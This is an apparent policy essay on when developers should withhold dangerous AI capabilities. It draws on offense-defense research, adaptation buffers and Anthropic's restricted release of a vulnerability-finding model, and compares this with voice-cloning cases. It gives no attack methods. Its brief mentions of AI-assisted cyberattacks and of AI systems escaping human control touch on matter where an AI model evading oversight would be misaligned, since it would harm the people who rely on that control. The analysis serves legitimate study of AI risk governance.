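*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which attackers fall in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps strong laboratories that had almost found it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights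 help people who can't afford to train a model.

A delay helps defenders if a good fix exists, enough people work on it and it is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet all three conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. It therefore makes sense for researchers to tell the software's maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

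Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the 2019 case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice to show how hard a social weakness can be to fix. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained, and no update can remove it. Software that detects fake voices would have to monitor private calls. Attackers can also use a detector to pick their best fakes. When the team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, filtered its articles with their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

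Applied to different capabilities, the framework gives quite different answers:

| Capability | Main defense | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Patches | The software's makers, then users who install the update |
| Imitating a voice | Checking identity in another way | Banks, employers and almost everyone with a phone |
| Helping someone make a pathogen | Vaccines, screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring | Governments, drug companies and laboratory suppliers |

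Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, but they were thinking mainly of systems that imitate people. A model that finds software flaws is closer to computer security research, where they consider openness safest. Even there, though, the software's makers usually learn of a flaw before the public does, so their argument supports giving such a model to defenders first.

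### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide spread. During this time, developers and governments know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner expects every such buffer to end, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If an ability first costs C to train and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, a team with a budget of B can afford it after

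ln(C / B) / ln(f) years

Suppose C is $100 million and B is $1 million. If f is 3.6, the rate implied by Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition, the wait is 3.6 years. If f is 10, it is two years. For a voice cloner as cheap as F5-TTS, the formula gives no wait for most companies. The formula only accounts for what a team can afford, so keeping methods secret can make the actual wait longer.

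Keeping a capability scarce forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She supports temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous models. She also wants better forecasts, because people have longer to prepare if they notice earlier that a capability is coming. Her suggested uses for that time include helping power and water companies improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery after an attack.

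She admits that adaptation may fail. Somebody might suddenly find a way to make public models much better at hacking, or the necessary repairs might take too long. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

Developers now talk in similar terms. In July 2026, Sam Altman said AI companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

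### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

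Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted release. Eleven other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

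*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. On October 6, Anthropic opened an application program for security professionals with three levels of access. The program includes a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Within six months, access had expanded from about 50 organizations to any security professional who qualifies.

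Anthropic chose its testers very differently than OpenAI did for its Voice Engine preview. OpenAI's partners did nothing that made banks safer from cloned voices. Many of Anthropic's partners owned the software at risk, and the withheld model was used for part of the defensive work.

Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write the patch, and every user has to install it. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. These are encouraging signs that defenders are using the time, but they don't show how much of the work came from Mythos Preview, since defenders have other AI tools.

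### Government access and Anthropic's pause

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, asking the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail strict safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

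Thirty days may be enough to test a model and warn a few companies. Researchers often wait about that long before publishing a single software flaw, and in 2019 one of the Brown students cited that practice to criticize OpenAI's much longer delay. But a model that finds thousands of flaws creates far more work than one flaw does, and 30 days would not be nearly enough time for a country to stop relying on familiar voices. Government access helps only if officials pass on what they learn to the people who can fix the problem.

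On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The six-week delay in that title is a separate measure that postpones the training of Anthropic's next model. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), its main purpose is to give the company time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

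Anthropic gave a more specific condition for ending its release pause than Microsoft did for VASA-1, which Microsoft said it would withhold until it was certain people would use the technology responsibly. Anthropic can improve a classifier and measure the result, whereas no company can be certain what its users will do. However, Amodei's statement gives no passing score or date, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has met its standard.

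Amodei hopes that other companies will follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that new employees often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Restraint could plausibly spread this way, but he has an obvious interest in the claim and gives no figures. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several well-known safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some argue it has sped up the AI race. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors at least did not punish it for the delay.

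### Attacks with cheap open models

Attackers could use AI in cyberattacks without Mythos Preview. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to hosted models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency thought ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

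This doesn't prove that restricting Mythos Preview failed, because the attackers were using forgotten keys and unprotected connections, which weaker models can find. A general release in April might have added attacks on flaws that only the best models could discover, and nobody can observe how many of those attacks the restriction prevented.

The report does show that, as with voice cloning, such a restriction doesn't delay anyone who is satisfied with a cheap open model. The resellers also show that restricting a hosted model depends on controlling who uses its accounts.

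### Where the comparison with voice models fails

| | Voice and face models | Models like Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A few thousand dollars for the final run of F5-TTS or VASA-1 | Computing clusters that may hold hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Published method | Detailed papers in most cases | Test results and examples, but no recipe |
| Who could build one | Many companies, university teams and some hobbyists | A handful of companies |
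| Defenders' main task | Changing how people check who is speaking | Repairing and updating software |

All four differences favor restraint with the newer models, but the advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Although few companies can build such models, Amodei writes that the leading American ones are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that restricts access alone would therefore probably have only a few months before a rival has something similar. That rival might also restrict access, as DeepMind did after overtaking GPT-3, which would delay misuse further.

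High training costs also don't prevent theft, because someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, though they still need powerful computers to run the model. Protecting an expensive model's weights may therefore matter more than keeping the method secret, so it makes sense for Anthropic to use part of its training delay to work on security.

Anthropic could hardly have avoided showing rivals what was possible, because it needed dozens of organizations to use Mythos Preview and to install the resulting patches quickly.

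The last row of the table is probably the most important. Software companies employ people to fix their products, and a fix protects everyone who installs it, though there are exceptions such as old hospital equipment that nobody updates. Martin also cites a warning from David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature. Preparing for capabilities that help people make pathogens is slower still, because a vaccine can take years and some viruses have none.

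### The case for openness

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. The Grover and Salesforce teams argued that researchers need access to dangerous tools to study them and build defenses. That argument has merit, because detectors for fake speech and faces often do badly on output from models they haven't seen. A list of approved defenders will leave some people out. Apple can join Project Glasswing easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not know the project exists. Anthropic let such maintainers apply, but this helps only those who hear about it.

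Long-lasting restrictions can also burden society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that governments can control to some extent. Model weights are files, so they have no comparable physical bottleneck. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open models improve, protecting systems matters more than keeping models away from adversaries, and compares protecting systems to preventing fraud.

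Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness has large benefits outside security, including scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, though they deliberately leave these out of their framework. They reject the common argument that a release does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That question is a good way to avoid looking only at a single model's marginal risk, but it is less useful to a developer whose competitors have already released their models.

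The case for releasing a model openly is strongest when good substitutes are already public. By 2026, another open voice cloner added little for fraudsters, while patients and people building detectors could still benefit from it. The case is much weaker when a model finds flaws that no public model can find, and nobody has had a chance to fix them yet.

### What to hold back, from whom and for how long

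A developer should decide whom it wants to delay before it decides what to withhold. Withholding only the weights, for example, won't delay a rival laboratory. A developer that mostly worries about teenagers humiliating classmates can leave the function out of its popular app or require real evidence of consent, even when open tools exist. If it can't tell who will misuse the model, it should offer a hosted version first, because it can still reverse that decision.

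A company that withholds a model can also publish material that helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI released samples of GPT-2's writing, which let outsiders work on detection without access to the larger models. A company that withholds a voice cloner could similarly release samples of cloned speech, made with the speakers' consent.

Early access should go to people who can fix the weakness, including those who aren't large customers. A developer that picks its own testers may prefer friendly ones, and testers who want to keep their access may hesitate to criticize. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

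How long a developer should wait before release depends on how fast defenders can work and how soon a substitute will arrive. Suppose software companies need four months to fix the worst flaws that a model can find, and a rival will probably release something similar after six. A four-month delay gives the companies time to finish. If the repairs take 24 months, a six-month delay covers only a quarter of the work, so the developer should help defenders choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first and warn everyone else early. Once an equally good substitute is freely available, further delay mostly hurts legitimate users, unless the developer's product would reach many more people.

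The developer should also say what needs to be done while the model is withheld, who will do it and how outsiders can tell when it is finished. In 2024, OpenAI asked banks to phase out voice authentication, but the request came with no deadline or commitment from any bank. Anthropic had partners who controlled the vulnerable software, and it promised a public report within 90 days. For its later release pause, it could publish the share of dangerous requests that its classifiers must block, and let an independent tester measure the share they do block.
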